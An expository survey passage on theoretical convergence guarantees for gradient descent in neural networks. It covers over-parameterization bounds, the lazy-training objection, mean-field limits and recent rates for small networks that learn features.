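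Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved a similar theorem for deep ReLU networks. The width and number of steps are polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and 1/s, where s is the smallest distance between two inputs. The number of steps also grows like log(1/ε). They did not work out the exponents, and they acknowledge that the polynomials are quite large. They find a ball around the random start in which the squared gradient is at least a positive multiple of the loss, so the ball contains no saddle or bad minimum. The ball is small, but so are the individual weights in a wide layer, and moving within the ball can change the outputs enough to fit all the data.

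Later work reduced the required width. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021) requires a width quadratic in the number of examples, n, and linear in the depth. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved a linear convergence rate when the number of parameters exceeds n², and Ji and Telgarsky reduced the width to a power of log n for classification with the logistic loss.

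For squared error and general data, a network needs about n parameters to fit n examples. With fewer, H has rank below n and λ = 0. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, show that about n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are also enough to keep λ well above zero at a standard random start. A network that size needs only about √n neurons. They assume a smooth activation and layers that do not widen much with depth, and their convergence theorem for gradient descent uses a specially chosen start. The logarithmic factor is (log n)⁸, which is about 190 million for the 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, so the theorem shows how the size must grow with n but does not give a practical size.

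### The objection that nothing is learned inside the network

In these proofs the network trains so easily because its weights hardly move. Near the starting point x₀, the outputs are almost linear in the parameters:

u(x) ≈ u(x₀) + ∇u(x₀)·(x − x₀).

Training then amounts to linear regression on the features ∇u(x₀), which the random initialisation has fixed. In this lazy regime, which also appeared in wide linear networks, the hidden neurons do not adapt to the data. Such adaptation, called feature learning, is widely seen as a main strength of neural networks. Dana and colleagues write that convergence in this regime comes "at the cost of being essentially a linear model".

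Ding and colleagues cite numerical evidence that practical training is not lazy, and Golikov notes that the kernels of realistic networks change during training. Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention a later proof that a three-layer network with skip connections can learn some functions more efficiently than any kernel method can. A proof that keeps H fixed cannot explain this advantage.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply that part of their account still holds outside the region their theorem covers. When they trained a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10, the weights left that region, but the gradient stayed large enough for ordinary descent steps to lower the loss without searching for directions of negative curvature. This is evidence about some networks and one kind of data, not a proof.

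### Convergence in the mean-field limit

Another approach forces neurons to move by scaling the output by 1/m instead of 1/√m, which makes it an average over neurons. The average can change by a fixed amount only if the typical neuron also changes by a fixed amount, however many neurons there are. With the factor 1/√m, each neuron needs to move only about 1/√m in a helpful direction to produce the same change in output.

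As m grows with this scaling, the list of neurons turns into a probability distribution over possible neurons. In this mean-field limit, gradient flow becomes a partial differential equation for that distribution. Mei and colleagues, Chizat and Bach, and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden showed in 2018 that this flow can reach a global minimum under suitable conditions, even though the hidden neurons change substantially.

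Chizat and Bach proved that if the starting distribution is spread out enough and the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. Like the theorems about avoiding strict saddles, this result gives no bound on the time, and it does not specify how many neurons are enough. The kernel proofs give explicit rates and widths, but they cover training with almost no feature learning.

### Rates for small networks that learn features

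Dana and colleagues obtain a convergence rate with few neurons and without relying on the lazy regime. They train both layers of a ReLU network with output scale 1/m by gradient flow, and assume that the n inputs are nearly orthogonal. Random inputs satisfy this with high probability if the dimension is at least of order n². If the width m is at least 4·log(n/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss converges to zero at an exponential rate of order 1/n or faster. Their loss is an average over the n examples, which alone slows the flow by a factor of n, so this is about as fast as in the kernel theorem for orthogonal inputs.

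The proof uses the PL inequality only along the path. The ratio of ‖∇f‖² to f stays positive as long as every example has at least one active neuron. Dana and colleagues prove that if an example starts with an active neuron whose output weight has the right sign, at least one such neuron stays active on that example throughout training. At a random start, a given neuron meets both conditions for a given example with probability ¼. The probability that some example has no such neuron is therefore at most n·(¾)ᵐ, which is below δ at the stated width.

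For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this means 47 neurons. But the inputs must have on the order of a million dimensions, so the network still has far more parameters than examples. Each neuron's output weight must also start at least as large as the length of its input weight vector, which common software defaults do not ensure. Dana and colleagues describe a network that fails to fit its data when this condition does not hold.

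These results need nearly orthogonal inputs because feature learning can itself cause training to fail. When the starting weights are small, neurons tend to turn towards a few common directions before they grow, an effect called early alignment. Boursier and Flammarion showed in 2024 that on highly correlated inputs, this can leave the network unable to fit the data. Nearly orthogonal inputs prevent this failure for starting weights of any scale. Dana and colleagues' result covers up to about √d examples in d dimensions, and they leave open whether this limit can be raised to order d.

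*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) removes the requirement of high dimension when the target is a linear function. The network has two ReLU neurons, which are just enough to represent such a function because b·x = max(b·x, 0) − max(−b·x, 0). With a number of examples proportional to the dimension d, gradient descent on both layers goes through a short initial phase and then converges at a linear rate, with probability exponentially close to one. The length of the initial phase grows only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink. The result holds even though the loss has many degenerate saddles, and it does not require the features to stay fixed.

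*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) derives a linear convergence rate for two-layer linear networks when a gap computed from the covariance of the initial weights is positive, which one can check directly. A narrow network can fail this condition even when the distribution its weights are drawn from satisfies it, because a small sample of neurons may not represent the distribution well. A wider network gives a more representative sample, and the weights do not have to stay near their starting values.
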